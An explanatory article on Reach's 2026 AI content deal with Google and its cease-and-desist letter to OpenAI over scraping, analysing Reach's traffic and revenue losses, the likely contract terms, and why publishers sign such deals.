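# Reach's AI content deal with Google and its cease-and-desist letter to OpenAI

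## What did Reach announce in October 2026?

Reach, the British company that publishes the Mirror, the Express and many regional newspapers and news websites, announced in October 2026 that Google would pay it for extra rights to its journalism. Its chief executive, Piers North, presented the deal as a model for agreements with other artificial intelligence companies. North also said that Reach had sent a cease-and-desist letter to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The letter is a formal demand to stop scraping (copying articles from websites by machine), which Reach says is unlawful.

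The Google deal is better documented than the letter to OpenAI. Reach and Google announced the deal publicly, and an executive from each company gave a statement. North is the only source for the letter, for the deal's length of about two years, and for the idea that other companies should copy the deal. Those three points come from secondary reports of remarks North made in October, and the exact wording, date and occasion of the remarks remain unclear.

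### The company and its chief executive

Reach has more than 120 brands across the UK and Ireland. Decision Marketing's *Reach brings in GenAI tool to combat Google Overviews* lists the Daily Star, the Manchester Evening News and BelfastLive among them. The company's 2025 revenue was £518.4m, according to Tobitt (2026) in *Reach CEO Piers North says AI approach ‘mixture of courtship and courts’*. In that interview for Press Gazette, a British trade magazine about journalism, North set out how Reach plans to deal with AI companies.

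North was Reach's chief revenue officer before becoming chief executive in March 2025. He talks about AI companies much as a seller talks about customers, including those who have not paid. He does not object to the technology. Reach's own sites, including those of the Express and the Daily Star, use DeeperDive, an AI tool from the advertising company Taboola that answers readers' questions using Reach's articles.

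Most of what Reach publishes is free to read. North told Tobitt that he expected most of the company's sites to have subscriptions by the end of 2026, but the scheme charges for premium articles and pages with fewer advertisements, and leaves most content free. Pages that don't require a login are fairly easy for machines to copy, so Reach has more content exposed to AI companies than a newspaper with a hard paywall does.

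### From March to October

The policy behind both October steps was already in place in the spring. Around the end of February 2026, Reach announced its first AI deal, with Amazon, which agreed to pay each time its voice assistant Alexa or its AI model Nova uses Reach's content. On 3 March, North told Tobitt that Reach had had "good conversations" with Google and Meta, while others were "being less receptive". Reach had also hired consultants on the US West Coast to be nearer the companies it wanted to negotiate with.

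North called the approach a "mixture of courtship and courts". Reach would talk to any AI company prepared to talk seriously. Others had to stay off its content, which it had marked with what North called "do not step on the grass" signs. He wanted a "value exchange" for the articles, whether an AI company acquired them by agreement or scraped them. He also appealed to AI companies' self-interest, saying that their systems need a supply of information and analysis to give accurate answers, and that somebody has to produce it.

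In the same article, Tobitt wrote that Press Gazette "understands" Reach to be considering legal action against OpenAI, but did not quote North on this. Journalists use that verb for information they trust but cannot attribute to a named person, so in March this was a credible but unconfirmed trade report. The October letter suggests the report was accurate. It does not show that Reach has decided to sue, since a letter costs little to send and does not commit the sender to further action.

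As of March, Reach was negotiating on its own, but it also had the option of working with other publishers. In late February the BBC, Sky News, the Telegraph, the Guardian and the Financial Times launched SPUR, a group that aims to set standard industry terms for AI scraping and payment. North told staff that Reach was talking to SPUR and to similar organisations in the United States. He told Tobitt that he broadly supported the initiative but wanted to know what Reach would get in return before committing money or staff.

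In *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs*, Tobitt (2026) reported on 16 September that the company proposed to cut a further 160 editorial jobs and close the websites Kent Live, Aberdeen Live and Galway Beo.

The trade magazine InPublishing reported the Google partnership four weeks later, on 13 October. *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an article drafted with AI and edited by a journalist, followed the next day. The partnership covers Reach's news content in the UK and Ireland and is part of a Google pilot programme for news and AI. Reach will take part in tests of experimental AI features. Hayley Cochrane, who runs Google's news partnerships in the UK and northern Europe, said Google would "pay for enhanced content rights". Neither company has explained exactly what those rights cover.

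North's statement for the announcement focused on what Reach can sell, namely real-time reporting, local knowledge and decades of archives. He said Reach was "pleased to work with those companies who recognise this value". This could be read as implying that OpenAI does not, though the sentence doesn't name the company.

On 15 October, two days after the InPublishing report, Google said that its news programme had grown to more than 400 publications worldwide, with CNN, the Financial Times and Axios among the new members. The Reuters report, carried by BNN Bloomberg as *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026), does not mention Reach, but it describes the same bargain in the same words, with Google paying publishers an undisclosed sum for "enhanced content rights". Reach therefore probably signed something close to a standard Google agreement, in which case the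 model that North recommends to other AI companies is largely Google's own.

North's October remarks went further than the joint announcement. He said the agreement would last about two years, a detail Google and Reach had not disclosed. He also offered it as a template for the rest of the industry, while the announcement had described only an arrangement between the two companies. The choice of template is a little odd because Reach already had its Amazon deal, which is publicly known to pay for each use, whereas the basis for Google's payments is undisclosed.

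According to North, Reach sent the cease-and-desist letter to OpenAI over scraping. In the terms he used in March, Google had leaned in and got the courtship, while OpenAI had now received what is usually the last step before court. This reading fits the policy well, but no public evidence shows that Reach planned the deal and the letter together or timed one to help the other.

Other rights holders have also signed a deal with one AI company while accusing another. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, has observed that publishers mostly either sign with AI companies or sue them, but occasionally do both. The closest parallel to Reach is Disney, which struck a comprehensive deal with OpenAI in December 2025. Axios' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google, alleging copyright infringement* (2025) reported the letter to Google on the same day. Reach has done the reverse,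 licensing to Google and accusing OpenAI. A legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, found no contradiction in Disney's conduct. Its reasoning, which would also apply to Reach, was that the letter was meant to stop use without permission, while the deal let Disney set the terms of use with permission.

Other publishers have also been in dispute with OpenAI. According to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), news publishers and others, led by The New York Times, brought around a dozen claims against the company between the end of 2023 and June 2026. One claimant, the Brazilian newspaper Folha, had by then settled and signed a commercial agreement with OpenAI, shortly after announcing a separate deal with Google.

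### How an AI company might use one local story

The dispute depends on a few technical terms, which are easier to tell apart with an invented example. Suppose a reporter at the Manchester Evening News attends a council meeting and learns that a public swimming pool will close in the spring. The paper publishes the story on its website the next morning, free to read.

Soon afterwards a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their content, requests the page. Reach has good reason to allow some crawlers, because the story would not appear in Google search without Google's. To keep others out, a publisher can use robots.txt, a file on its website that lists which pages crawlers may visit. The file does not block crawlers that ignore it, and Press Gazette reported in June 2026 that AI companies widely ignore such notices. When an AI company's crawler copies the pool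 story without permission, publishers call it scraping, although permitted crawlers copy pages in the same way.

The AI company can do two different things with its copy of the story. The first is to use it for training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A large language model produces text, and its developer builds it by running it over a vast quantity of existing text and adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, until it predicts that text well. The pool story is a minute part of that text. It leaves some trace in the parameters, but usually no one can locate it. If training ended before the council met, the model contains nothing about the closure.

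The other use is grounding. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether the pool is closing. The system searches for current pages, fetches the Manchester Evening News story and gives it to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer that may depend entirely on that story. The resident learns what the reporter found out and may never open the newspaper's page, even if the answer includes a link.

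CNN's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, concerns this second use. CNN alleges that Perplexity copied more than 17,000 stories, videos, images and other items to build a search index that supplies the material to language models in real time, as they respond to users (Bloomberg Government, *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The allegations show how the terms are related, since a company gets text by crawling and scraping before it uses that text for grounding.

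The distinction also affects payment. Each time a chatbot fetches the pool story for a resident, the company running it can record the use and pay a fee. Amazon's promise to pay Reach for every use fits that arrangement. Training has no such obvious unit to charge for, because the developer uses the article while building the model, and the article then influences every answer the model gives, usually not visibly.

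The AI company may never have visited the Manchester Evening News. Reach syndicates and licenses its articles, so a crawler can pick up the pool story from another website that carries it lawfully. North told Tobitt that scrapers are hard to block for this reason and because they can ignore signals to keep out.

Suppose Reach finds details from the pool story in a chatbot's answers and its lawyers send the AI company a cease-and-desist letter. In such a letter, the sender typically identifies the material, explains why it considers the copying unlawful, demands that the copying stop and threatens legal action if it does not. The letter is not a court order, and no court has yet considered the claim. The recipient can comply, dispute the claim, offer to negotiate or not reply. Google, for instance, responded publicly to Disney's letter by saying that the two companies had a long and mutually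 beneficial relationship and that it would "continue to engage".

North's description of the letter to OpenAI as a complaint about scraping therefore doesn't make clear what Reach objects to. Reach could be objecting to the copying of its pages, to training on them, to answers grounded in them, or to all of these, and each objection would need different evidence.

### What is not public

The contract with Google may well stay private. In August 2026 Press Gazette reported its understanding that Google's AI deals with UK publishers include non-disclosure agreements. Two months on, these points about Reach's deal and its letter remained undisclosed or unclear:

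- how much Google pays Reach, and how the two companies calculate it
- which Reach titles the deal covers, which AI features Google will test with them, and whether the "enhanced" rights extend to training
- when the term of about two years begins, and on what conditions either side can leave early
- the text and date of the letter to OpenAI, the articles it concerns, its legal grounds and any deadline in it
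- North's exact words about the template and the letter
- whether OpenAI has replied

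## Why does Reach want money from AI companies?

Reach gives away most of its journalism and sells advertising beside it, so its websites earn less when fewer people visit. Visits have fallen steeply since the second half of 2025, mainly because Google is sending fewer readers. North was looking for ways to replace the income well before the Google deal. In Digiday's *‘The Big Bang has happened’*, a late 2025 interview, he said that if the search market was going to change, "we need to find compensation methods".

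### What a visit earns

Without AI, a resident who wants to know whether the local swimming pool is closing types the question into Google, sees the Manchester Evening News headline and taps it. As the page loads, software offers its advertising spaces in an automatic auction, and advertisers' software bids to show this reader an ad. The winner pays, intermediaries take a cut and Reach keeps the rest. The industry calls this programmatic advertising. One page view brings in so little that publishers measure their revenue per thousand views.

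A site that depends on such small sums tends to carry many ads. Reach has drawn criticism for cluttered pages, and North told Digiday that this was a necessary trade-off for keeping the sites free.

The resident may also go on to do something more valuable, such as reading a second story, registering with an email address or coming back another day, when the site can offer a subscription. Reach has millions of registered users and uses their data to choose the articles and advertisements they see.

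Now suppose the resident gets the answer from a chatbot, or from AI Overviews, the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. If the resident doesn't click through, no page loads and no auction runs. Reach also loses the chance of a registration or a second visit, but it has still paid a reporter to cover the council meeting.

Only part of Reach's digital income is exposed in this way. The company divides that income into "direct" revenue, from its own dealings with advertisers, agencies or consumers, and "indirect" revenue, from programmatic advertising on its own sites and from outside platforms such as Facebook. Activity on its own sites directly affects about 33% of digital revenue, according to the investor presentation described in PPC Land's *Reach halves dividend to 1.44p as Google referrals cut 55% of traffic* (2026). That was about £18m in the first half of 2026,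 or 8% of total revenue, about three quarters of which still comes from print.

### The results

The figures below come from Reach's *Annual Results for year ended 31 December 2025* (2026) and its most recent full results, the half-year report published on 22 July (Reach, 2026).

| | 2025 | Change on 2024 | First half of 2026 | Change on first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | £518.4m | −3.7% | £232.9m | −9.0% |
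| Print revenue | £388.1m | −4.6% | £178.0m | −8.3% |
| Digital revenue | £128.9m | −0.9% | £54.2m | −11.4% |
| Adjusted operating profit | £104.7m | +2.4% | £43.0m | −4.1% |
| Statutory operating result | £160.1m loss | from £74.2m profit | £43.5m loss | from £29.7m profit |
| Page views on Reach's own sites | not given | −8% | not given | −40% |

Newspapers and trade magazines usually quote a 2025 profit of £104.7m for Reach, which excludes items that the company regards as distorting its underlying performance. The largest was a non-cash write-down of £222.8m on its titles and other assets. The write-down reflected lower expectations for digital revenue, which Reach blamed on other sites sending it fewer readers and on a weak economy.

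Reach's decline in 2025 was more abrupt than the annual figures suggest. Its audience grew in the first half of the year. *Slow digital growth sees Reach revenue fall in third quarter* (Tobitt, 2025) reported that by mid-October page views were down only 1% for the year so far. But Similarweb estimates published by Digiday showed that visits to a group of Reach's mostly national sites were about 30% lower that month than a year earlier. Digital revenue, which had grown in each of the first three quarters, fell by 7.8% in the fourth.

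Reach's digital revenue has held up far better than its page views. In the first half of 2026, revenue fell by 11.4% and page views fell by 40%, while Reach says its revenue per thousand page views rose by 49%. The published percentages are consistent with Reach dividing all its digital revenue by the page views on its own sites. That calculation gives a rise of about 48%, and it also reproduces the 8% rise Reach reported for 2025. If Reach does calculate the figure this way, money earned on Facebook or YouTube raises it, although no Reach page earned that money. PPC Land is therefore probably too generous in concluding that better returns on each page absorbed most of the damage. Advertisers may also be paying more per page, but the 49% doesn't show how much more.

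Digital revenue also fell faster as the half-year went on. After it fell by 8.1% in the first quarter, the company said that audiences on its sites were "showing signs of stabilisation", Cutler (2026) reported in *Reach cautious on digital revenue outlook after quarterly sales fall*. Digital revenue then fell by 14.5% in the second quarter. The steeper fall is compatible with stabilising audiences, because Reach was comparing itself with the spring of 2025, when its audience was still growing.

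### Why the traffic fell

By 2024 Reach got more visits from Google Discover than from any other outside source. Discover is a feed of recommended articles that appears by default on Android phones and in the Google app. It often recommended Reach's lifestyle pieces, first-person stories and non-football sports reports, but was less useful for hard news. In March 2026 Tobitt reported that visits from Discover had fallen by almost 50% in the second half of 2025. North said that search traffic was "relatively stable", but that Reach had always had much less of it.

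Publishers lose readers from Discover and from search in different ways. Someone scrolling through Discover has not asked a question, so an AI summary in search does not directly replace that visit. Discover visits depend instead on which items Google chooses to put in the feed. Marfeel, a company that analyses newsroom traffic, found that YouTube results and posts from X seemed to be taking space that news publishers used to have. North told Digiday, "We genuinely don't know what happened." A few months later, he said he suspected a connection with Google's "realignment around the AI world", but acknowledged that Reach could not see how Google makes these choices.

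Search may not have been as stable as North suggested. Reach said its total traffic from Google fell 46% in the second half of 2025. If Discover fell by just under 50% and search did not fall at all, Discover must have supplied more than nine tenths of Reach's Google traffic beforehand, which is possible. If its share was smaller, search fell too, and by much more than "relatively stable" implies. Google referrals were down 55% in the first half of 2026, but that figure also combines search and Discover.

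AI summaries probably explain some of the loss, since publishers with different audiences have lost search visits too. PPC Land cites data from Chartbeat, another traffic analysis company, showing that small publishers lost 60% of their search visits over two years and medium-sized ones lost 47%. The supply of advertising space on publishers' sites in the UK and US fell by 40% in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from Ozone, an advertising alliance of publishers. Meier (2026), in *Reach is “At the Start” of Monetising Content in the AI Era*, attributed that fall to AI Overviews and chatbots.

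Still, some of Reach's trouble is specific to Reach. Prolific North's *Reach's Northern giants suffer steep audience falls* (2026) reported that several titles owned by Newsquest, a rival regional publisher, had grown significantly while Reach's big northern brands shrank. One plausible explanation is that Reach had done unusually well out of Discover and so had more to lose. In its *Interim Results* (2023), Reach had blamed an earlier fall in page views on Facebook's decision to give news less prominence.

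Reach therefore has a better argument for being paid for its articles than for being compensated for lost traffic. An AI company that uses the pool story benefits from it whether or not Discover has stopped recommending the Express. The argument for compensation is especially hard to make against OpenAI, which has no influence over what Discover shows. Google, which is now paying Reach, is the company that most clearly sent it fewer readers.

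By July 2026, the exact cause of the lost referrals mattered less to Reach's planning. North told investors that audiences had steadied over the previous 100 days, but that the company had to assume the referrals were "unlikely to recover".

### Subscriptions, video and job cuts

Reach has been trying to depend less on Google in other ways. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Reach hits 50,000 paid subscribers in under nine months* that the Manchester Evening News launched the company's first digital subscription in November 2025, and that Reach had 50,000 paying digital subscribers across 19 brands by August 2026. Its target is 75,000 by the end of the year. Most titles charge £4.99 a month, Mirror+ costs £3.99 and Express Premium £6.99. North has been fairly candid about how basic the product is, telling investors in July that Reach had "really" just launched paywalls.

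Subscriptions also change which stories are worth writing. Reach used to give reporters page-view targets and urge them to file several stories a day, which made sense when Google might send many readers to any of them. In July North announced a move away from volume and towards original work. Tobitt (2026) called this a major change for the company in *Reach moves away from ‘volume’ as traffic, revenue and share price plunge*. Two months later David Higgerson, who runs Reach's editorial operation, described the benefits of subscriptions for court reporting and investigations (Tobitt, 2026, *Reach online subs have 'opened door' to more court and investigative reporting*).

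Reach has also put more than 100 video specialists into its newsrooms and studio. Revenue from the studio grew by over 70% in the first half of 2026, and income from outside platforms by more than 90%, though a view there earns Reach less than one on its own site. Video, too, depends on programmatic advertising, which is sold through automated auctions. Reach's total video revenue fell by 3% in 2025 because these auctions brought in less, despite strong growth in sponsorship.

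So far, Reach has protected its profit mainly by cutting costs. Before one-off items, it spent about £22m less in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, nearly matching the £23.1m fall in revenue. Its average number of employees dropped from 3,555 to 3,023. In September, it proposed a net cut of 160 editorial jobs, removing about 220 posts and creating 60 new ones, many of them in subscriptions and longer video. Tobitt reported that Higgerson told staff the three websites due to close were in places where Reach was not the leading local publisher.

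Local reporting is a large part of what North offers AI companies, and every round of cuts could leave Reach with less of it to license.

### How large would a licence fee have to be?

Reach's digital revenue fell by £6.9m, from £61.1m in the first half of 2025 to £54.2m in the first half of 2026. If the second half showed the same year-on-year fall, Reach would need about £13.8m in licence fees to cover the shortfall for the year. That is 11% of its digital revenue in 2025 and less than 3% of its total revenue.

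The estimate is rough. Of the £6.9m, £6.0m came from indirect revenue, the part most sensitive to traffic. The other £0.9m came from direct revenue, where Reach had chosen to move away from less profitable local advertisers, so it would be unfair to blame Google or AI for that part. Counting only indirect revenue lowers the yearly estimate to £12m. But if digital revenue kept falling at the second quarter's rate of 14.5%, the shortfall against 2025 would be nearer £19m.

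Subscriptions will not replace the £13.8m soon. At £4.99 a month, 50,000 subscribers bring in about £3m a year, and 75,000 would bring in £4.5m, before any discounts. Reach would need about 230,000 to replace the full amount. A licence fee is attractive by comparison because the articles already exist and the income doesn't have to depend on visits to the site.

Nobody outside Reach and Google knows how much of the gap Google's money fills. In July, before the Google deal, North told Tobitt that revenue from real-time marketplaces, where AI companies pay small sums to use articles, was "very, very small". Reach was also earning money from Amazon and a financial information company, but did not publish the amounts.

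Even a fee of £13.8m would not solve Reach's larger problem, the decline of print. Print revenue fell by £16.1m in the same six months, more than twice the fall in digital revenue, and the number of newspapers sold dropped by 22%. Reach must also pay £57m into its old pension schemes in 2026, about the same in 2027, and £15m in 2028. It has already halved its interim dividend, partly because of these payments. A two-year deal that started in autumn 2026 would bring in money through the end of the high pension payments in 2027 and expire in autumn 2028.

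## What is Google paying Reach for?

Google calls what it is buying from Reach "enhanced content rights". Google already copied publishers' websites for search without paying, so "enhanced" suggests that it is buying something beyond its existing use of Reach's articles. The best clues to what that might be are Google's other descriptions of the news AI pilot that Reach has joined, and what publishers have told journalists about their own contracts.

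North remains the only source for the deal's length of about two years. Ponsford (2026) reported in *The prisoner’s dilemma*, an August article for Press Gazette, that Google's AI deals run for two years. This makes North's figure easy to believe but doesn't confirm it, because Ponsford was describing Google's offers to UK publishers in general.

The announcement is especially vague about payment. Abu-Fadel pointed out that readers can't tell whether Google pays before or after it uses an article, or whether the amount depends on use. The announcement also doesn't mention Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, and the companies did not promise that the public will ever see the experimental features. The deal could be anything from a fee for some trial summaries in Google News to a licence for Reach's whole archive, based on this wording.

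### The pilot and its predecessor

Google launched the pilot on 10 December 2025. *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, by Google vice-presidents Stein and Zaidi (2025), listed nine of the first partners, including the Guardian, The Washington Post, Der Spiegel, El País and The Times of India. Google was testing AI-written article overviews on these publications' Google News pages, as well as audio briefings. Both would credit the publisher and link to its article.

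For the swimming pool story, that might mean a few AI-written sentences about the closure on the Manchester Evening News page in Google News, with a link to the story underneath. A reader would have to go to that page first, so the newspaper would probably lose far fewer visits to the feature than to an AI Overview at the top of search results. If the pilot involved nothing else, Reach would be selling very little.

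Google described its arrangements for Gemini separately from the pilot, saying that the Associated Press, the South Korean news agency Yonhap and two other organisations would supply real-time information to the app. But in June 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google was offering to promote the pilot's publishers in article overviews in Gemini as well as in Google News.

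Google counted more than 200 publications in the pilot in early August 2026, and that number had also roughly doubled by mid-October. Because the count is of publications rather than companies, Reach's 120 or so brands may account for a good part of the increase.

*Google announces AI deals with publishers* (Ponsford, 2025) traced the pilot to Google News Showcase. Google started Showcase in 2020 and said it would pay publishers around the world $1bn over three years to appear in it. In the UK, national newspapers and the larger regional groups each received more than £1m a year. Ponsford wrote that many people regard Showcase as a way for Google to buy goodwill and hold off regulation. Google paid most generously in Australia, where lawmakers were pressing it hardest, which gives this view some support.

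If Reach was receiving a Showcase fee and the pilot payment replaces it, only the difference is extra income. Most major UK publishers joined Showcase. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* reports that an unnamed source told The Information that Google plans to end the annual fee it pays publishers for featuring their articles in Google News, and that those who refuse the pilot will eventually lose it. Google told Ponsford in August that it was still renewing Showcase agreements. These accounts could both be true for a while, since Google could renew agreements in a programme it plans to end.

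### Why Google doesn't call it licensing

At the launch, Google said it paid for "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs". A display right is permission to show more of an article than, say, a headline and a short extract. An API here is a direct data feed. Reach's publishing system could use it to send the pool story's headline, text and time of publication in a standard form as soon as the story was ready, and to send any correction the same way. That would be useful to Google, which can't get the same service by crawling, because its crawler copies the whole web page and software then has to separate the article from the advertisements and menus around it.

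The wording has since changed slightly. In *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, Erickson, Google's head of government affairs, described the pilot as paying for "enhanced content rights and specialized delivery methods", dropping the word "display". Content rights could include uses in which nobody sees the article, such as training. One word in a corporate statement is weak evidence, but Google and Reach did choose the broader phrase.

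Buttle (2025), who works on platform strategy and policy, thought the launch wording was deliberate. *Google's AI deals repeat Showcase playbook* noted that Google spoke of paying for display and delivery and avoided mentioning payment for the use of articles in AI. Buttle thought the advertised products were mostly for show, and that Google's real aim was to keep its access to articles for search and AI before regulators could give publishers more control. Buttle argued instead for a proper marketplace in which publishers set prices and earned money each time an AI product summarised their work. Buttle was writing within a week of the launch, when the contracts were secret, and so relied on the wording and the history of Showcase. Ponsford's report eight months later supports the part about access.

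Jason Kint, who runs the American publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, told Ponsford that Google bundles rights into larger deals to avoid putting a price on the content itself. He said Google's profit margins would suffer if it had to pay every publisher for a content licence. If the price for AI use of one newspaper's articles were visible, every other newspaper would use it as a starting point in negotiations.

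Google probably also has a legal reason for not calling the deal a licence. It maintains that training on publicly available web pages is lawful, and paying for a licence to do so would seem inconsistent with that position. Google does use the word where the law gives publishers a specific right. Google's *Providing more data about news results in the EU* (2024) calls another scheme, Extended News Previews, "a licensing program" and part of Google's compliance with Article 15 of the European copyright directive, which gives news publishers rights over the online reuse of their work. Erickson said that scheme includes more than 5,500 European publications and covers the display of their content in AI search features. The UK did not adopt Article 15, but Ireland, where Reach also publishes, did. Neither company has said whether the new deal treats Reach's Irish titles differently.

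Tobitt (2026), in *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers*, reported that the Financial Times's chief executive, Jon Slade, announced "a deal licensing FT journalism into a series of AI pilot projects" at a London conference on 11 February 2026. One side of the programme therefore talks about licensing and the other about partnership. The choice of word probably has little effect on what Google may do, since permission to use copyright material is a licence whatever the parties call it. It has more effect on what Google appears to concede to publishers it hasn't paid.

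Slade acknowledged that the agreement was open-ended: "We don't yet know precisely where this will take us." The Financial Times had, in other words, sold rights for products that Google was still working out. Reach may be in a similar position, which would help to explain why its announcement describes so few features. At the same conference, Sulina Connal, who leads Google's news partnerships in Europe, said the company was testing different kinds of deal and planned both a "slightly more scaled approach" and some "more focused deals". Reach's use of Google's stock phrases suggests that its deal is the scaled kind.

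### Google's case for paying publishers

Google has publicly justified paying publishers without admitting that it has to. Brooker (2026), in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*, described a June policy paper in which the company defended training on public web data but accepted that responsible developers should let websites opt out through machine-readable tags. Websites can add Google's own tag, Google-Extended, to their robots.txt files to opt their pages out of training future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app. Google said that such controls "enable markets to work", presumably because a website that can withhold its pages has something to sell. It also said it was testing payments to websites whose content, through grounding, makes AI answers noticeably fresher and more accurate.

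Reach's local reporting fits this argument well, because Google needs the Manchester Evening News story, or another like it, to answer a question about the pool. The argument is weaker for Reach's archive. If training on public pages is lawful, Google owes nothing for old articles that are already free to read online. Google might pay for old newspapers that Reach never put on the open web, since Erickson wrote that it does pay for some specialised, non-public material. Neither company has said whether Reach is supplying any such material.

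Erickson listed paid grounding separately from the news pilot, as a collaboration "beyond news". By Google's description, then, Reach's deal does not necessarily cover grounding.

Google could also be paying Reach to leave its articles available. Reach can use the Google-Extended control, and the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* describes a June 2026 decision by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator, that Google must let news publishers opt out of AI Overviews and training. Google had reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from the pilot if they opted out of AI Overviews (Tobitt, 2026, *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out*). If that condition applies to Reach, part of the fee is payment for not opting out.

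### What the UK contracts reportedly contain

Ponsford's August article gives the fullest account of what Google wants in return for its money. Google was offering most major UK news publishers confidential deals that included access to their content for training, grounding and AI Mode. Press Gazette understood that Google presented the terms as take-it-or-leave-it, and that they included non-disclosure agreements and no-sue clauses, which bar a publisher from bringing certain claims against Google. One major publisher that planned to sign said it could leave the deal with 90 days' notice.

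These reports cover Google's UK offers, and nobody has confirmed any of the terms for Reach. Ponsford relied largely on unnamed sources. When Press Gazette asked Google how the deals worked and how much money they involved, it gave a general description of the programme and did not address the reported terms. But Reach announced its place in the same programme only ten weeks later, so its terms are likely to be similar.

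| Announced for Reach | Reported of similar deals | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Google pays for "enhanced content rights" | Access for training, grounding and AI Mode, according to Ponsford | Whether Reach's rights include any of these |
| The deal covers news content in the UK and Ireland | The UK offers cover everything a publisher produces, according to Ponsford | Which Reach titles are in, and whether the archive is |
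| Reach will test experimental AI features | Article overviews and audio briefings in Google News | Which features Reach will test, and whether Google will release them |
| Google pays Reach | "Single figure millions" a year each for the Guardian and the Financial Times | The price, how Google calculates it, and whether it replaces a Showcase fee |
| No length in the announcement; North later said about two years | Two years, with a 90-day exit for one publisher | The start date, and who can leave early |
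| Nothing about legal claims or secrecy | No-sue clauses and non-disclosure agreements | Whether Reach has given up any claims, and over what period |

Training would be the hardest of these permissions to take back. If Google trains a model on the pool story during the contract, Reach might be able to keep its articles out of later models once the contract ends, but traces of the story would remain in the existing model's parameters. So a two-year training licence is close to a permanent sale of whatever Google trains on in those two years.

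The evidence that the pilot includes training is fairly good but not conclusive. Ponsford reported training as part of the offer, while The Information's source said only that the rights could include it. North's reference to decades of archives may be further, weak evidence. Old articles are generally more useful for training than for answering questions about today's news, but a chatbot could also retrieve them to answer questions about the past.

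Permission for grounding is more like a subscription. Google could fetch the pool story whenever a resident asked about it, but would have to stop when the permission ran out. Google would use the story this way in products such as AI Mode, which is probably among the worst for Reach's traffic. Buttle wrote that only 5% of AI Mode searches end in a click to another website. At that rate, if 1,000 residents asked about the pool, about 50 would click through to a website, and not all of them to the Manchester Evening News.

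If Google paid for each use, Reach would earn more as more people got its reporting through AI Mode, which would offset some of the lost advertising revenue. A flat fee would stay the same however many people used it. Buttle expected flat fees, for which Showcase is the obvious precedent.

If the terms were take-it-or-leave-it, Reach accepted Google's standard contract and had little say over the price or the rights included. The Financial Times may have had more room to negotiate. Slade called the talks "a long road" and thanked Google for recognising what mattered to the newspaper in a licensing arrangement. Slade's comments came six months before Ponsford's article, and Google may have settled on standard terms in between.

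A non-disclosure agreement would stop Reach from telling other publishers what it had agreed. Google would then know the price of every deal while each publisher knew only its own, which would give Google a considerable advantage in the next negotiation. Such an agreement would also explain the gaps in the announcement. North mentioned that the deal lasts two years, but Reach could still have signed one, since a confidentiality clause can cover the price without covering the length.

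How much Reach would give up under a no-sue clause depends on which claims the clause covers. A narrow clause would prevent lawsuits only over uses that the contract permits, so Reach would lose almost nothing. A broad clause could also cover copying from before the deal. Reach could not then sue over articles that Google had used to train earlier models, even if a court later found such training unlawful. Neither version would normally protect OpenAI, which is not a party to the contract.

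One of Ponsford's sources, a person with close knowledge of Google, considered this clause the whole point of the agreements. The source called them "no-sue deals" with no product value and said Google was "renting peace". This would explain why Google pays for material it says it may use for free. But the claim that the deals have no product value probably goes too far, because a live feed of local news is of some use to Google, whose chatbot answers questions about it. If Google is only renting peace, Reach could sue once the contract ends. Whether it could sue over past copying would depend on whether it had released those claims permanently or only agreed not to bring them for two years.

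The 90-day exit would make the two-year term less binding. Reach could leave if the fee didn't make up for the readers it lost to AI Mode, or if another buyer wanted exclusive rights. Ponsford's source described only the publisher's right to leave. If Google had the same right, Reach could count on only about three months of payments at a time, and would be unwise to rely on the money for its 2027 pension contributions.

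The only published guide to the amount is Ponsford's "single figure millions" a year for the Guardian and the Financial Times. Both newspapers depend mainly on their readers for income, and Reach publishes many more titles, so its fee could be quite different. But if Reach's fee is in the same range, even £9.9m a year would cover less than three quarters of the roughly £13.8m shortfall in its digital revenue, and £2m about a seventh.

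## Why sign with Google instead of refusing?

Even a small fee could be worth taking if Reach would have lost more by refusing it. Google uses the same crawler, Googlebot, to collect pages for its AI answers and for the search results that send readers to publishers. The Google-Extended tag did not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, which Google runs as part of search. Until recently, a publisher that tried to keep the swimming pool story out of an AI Overview therefore risked losing readers from ordinary search results.

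Few publishers could risk refusing Google. Ponsford reported that Google's platforms attracted 36 billion page views in the UK in April 2026, more than the next 24 biggest website publishers combined.

Refusing Google's contract would not have kept a publisher's reporting out of AI Overviews if the publisher stayed in search. For a publisher that planned to stay, the fee was extra income for something Google was already doing, although Google's contracts reportedly asked for more than that, including a promise not to sue.

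### Why each publisher signs

An adviser to major publishers told Ponsford that Google's offers put them in a "prisoner's dilemma". In this game theory problem, two parties each make the choice that is better for themselves, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the usual example, police separately offer each of two suspects a lighter sentence for giving evidence against the other.

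Suppose Reach and one rival cover much the same news, and each must decide whether to sign with Google or withhold its articles from Google's AI. The invented numbers below represent everything Reach gets from each combination of choices, including fees, visits and bargaining power.

| | Rival refuses | Rival signs |
|---|---|---|
| **Reach refuses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Reach signs** | 4 | 1 |

If Reach and its rival both refuse, Google has no good source for the stories they cover and has to offer a better price, so each gets a payoff of 3. If only Reach signs, it gets a fee and all the links in Google's answers, for a payoff of 4. The rival gets 0 because Google can answer without it. If both sign, Google could manage without either one, so it pays little and each gets 1.

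Signing is better for Reach whatever the rival does. If the rival refuses, Reach gets 4 by signing and 3 by refusing. If the rival signs, Reach gets 1 by signing and 0 by refusing. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so both sign and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had refused. With these numbers, each publisher that signs gains 1 and reduces the other's payoff by 3.

Ponsford's source said that, for a publisher, "there is no upside to saying no" and that competitors had "already caved". The Guardian and the Financial Times had signed by August, so by October Reach was choosing between the two numbers in the right-hand column.

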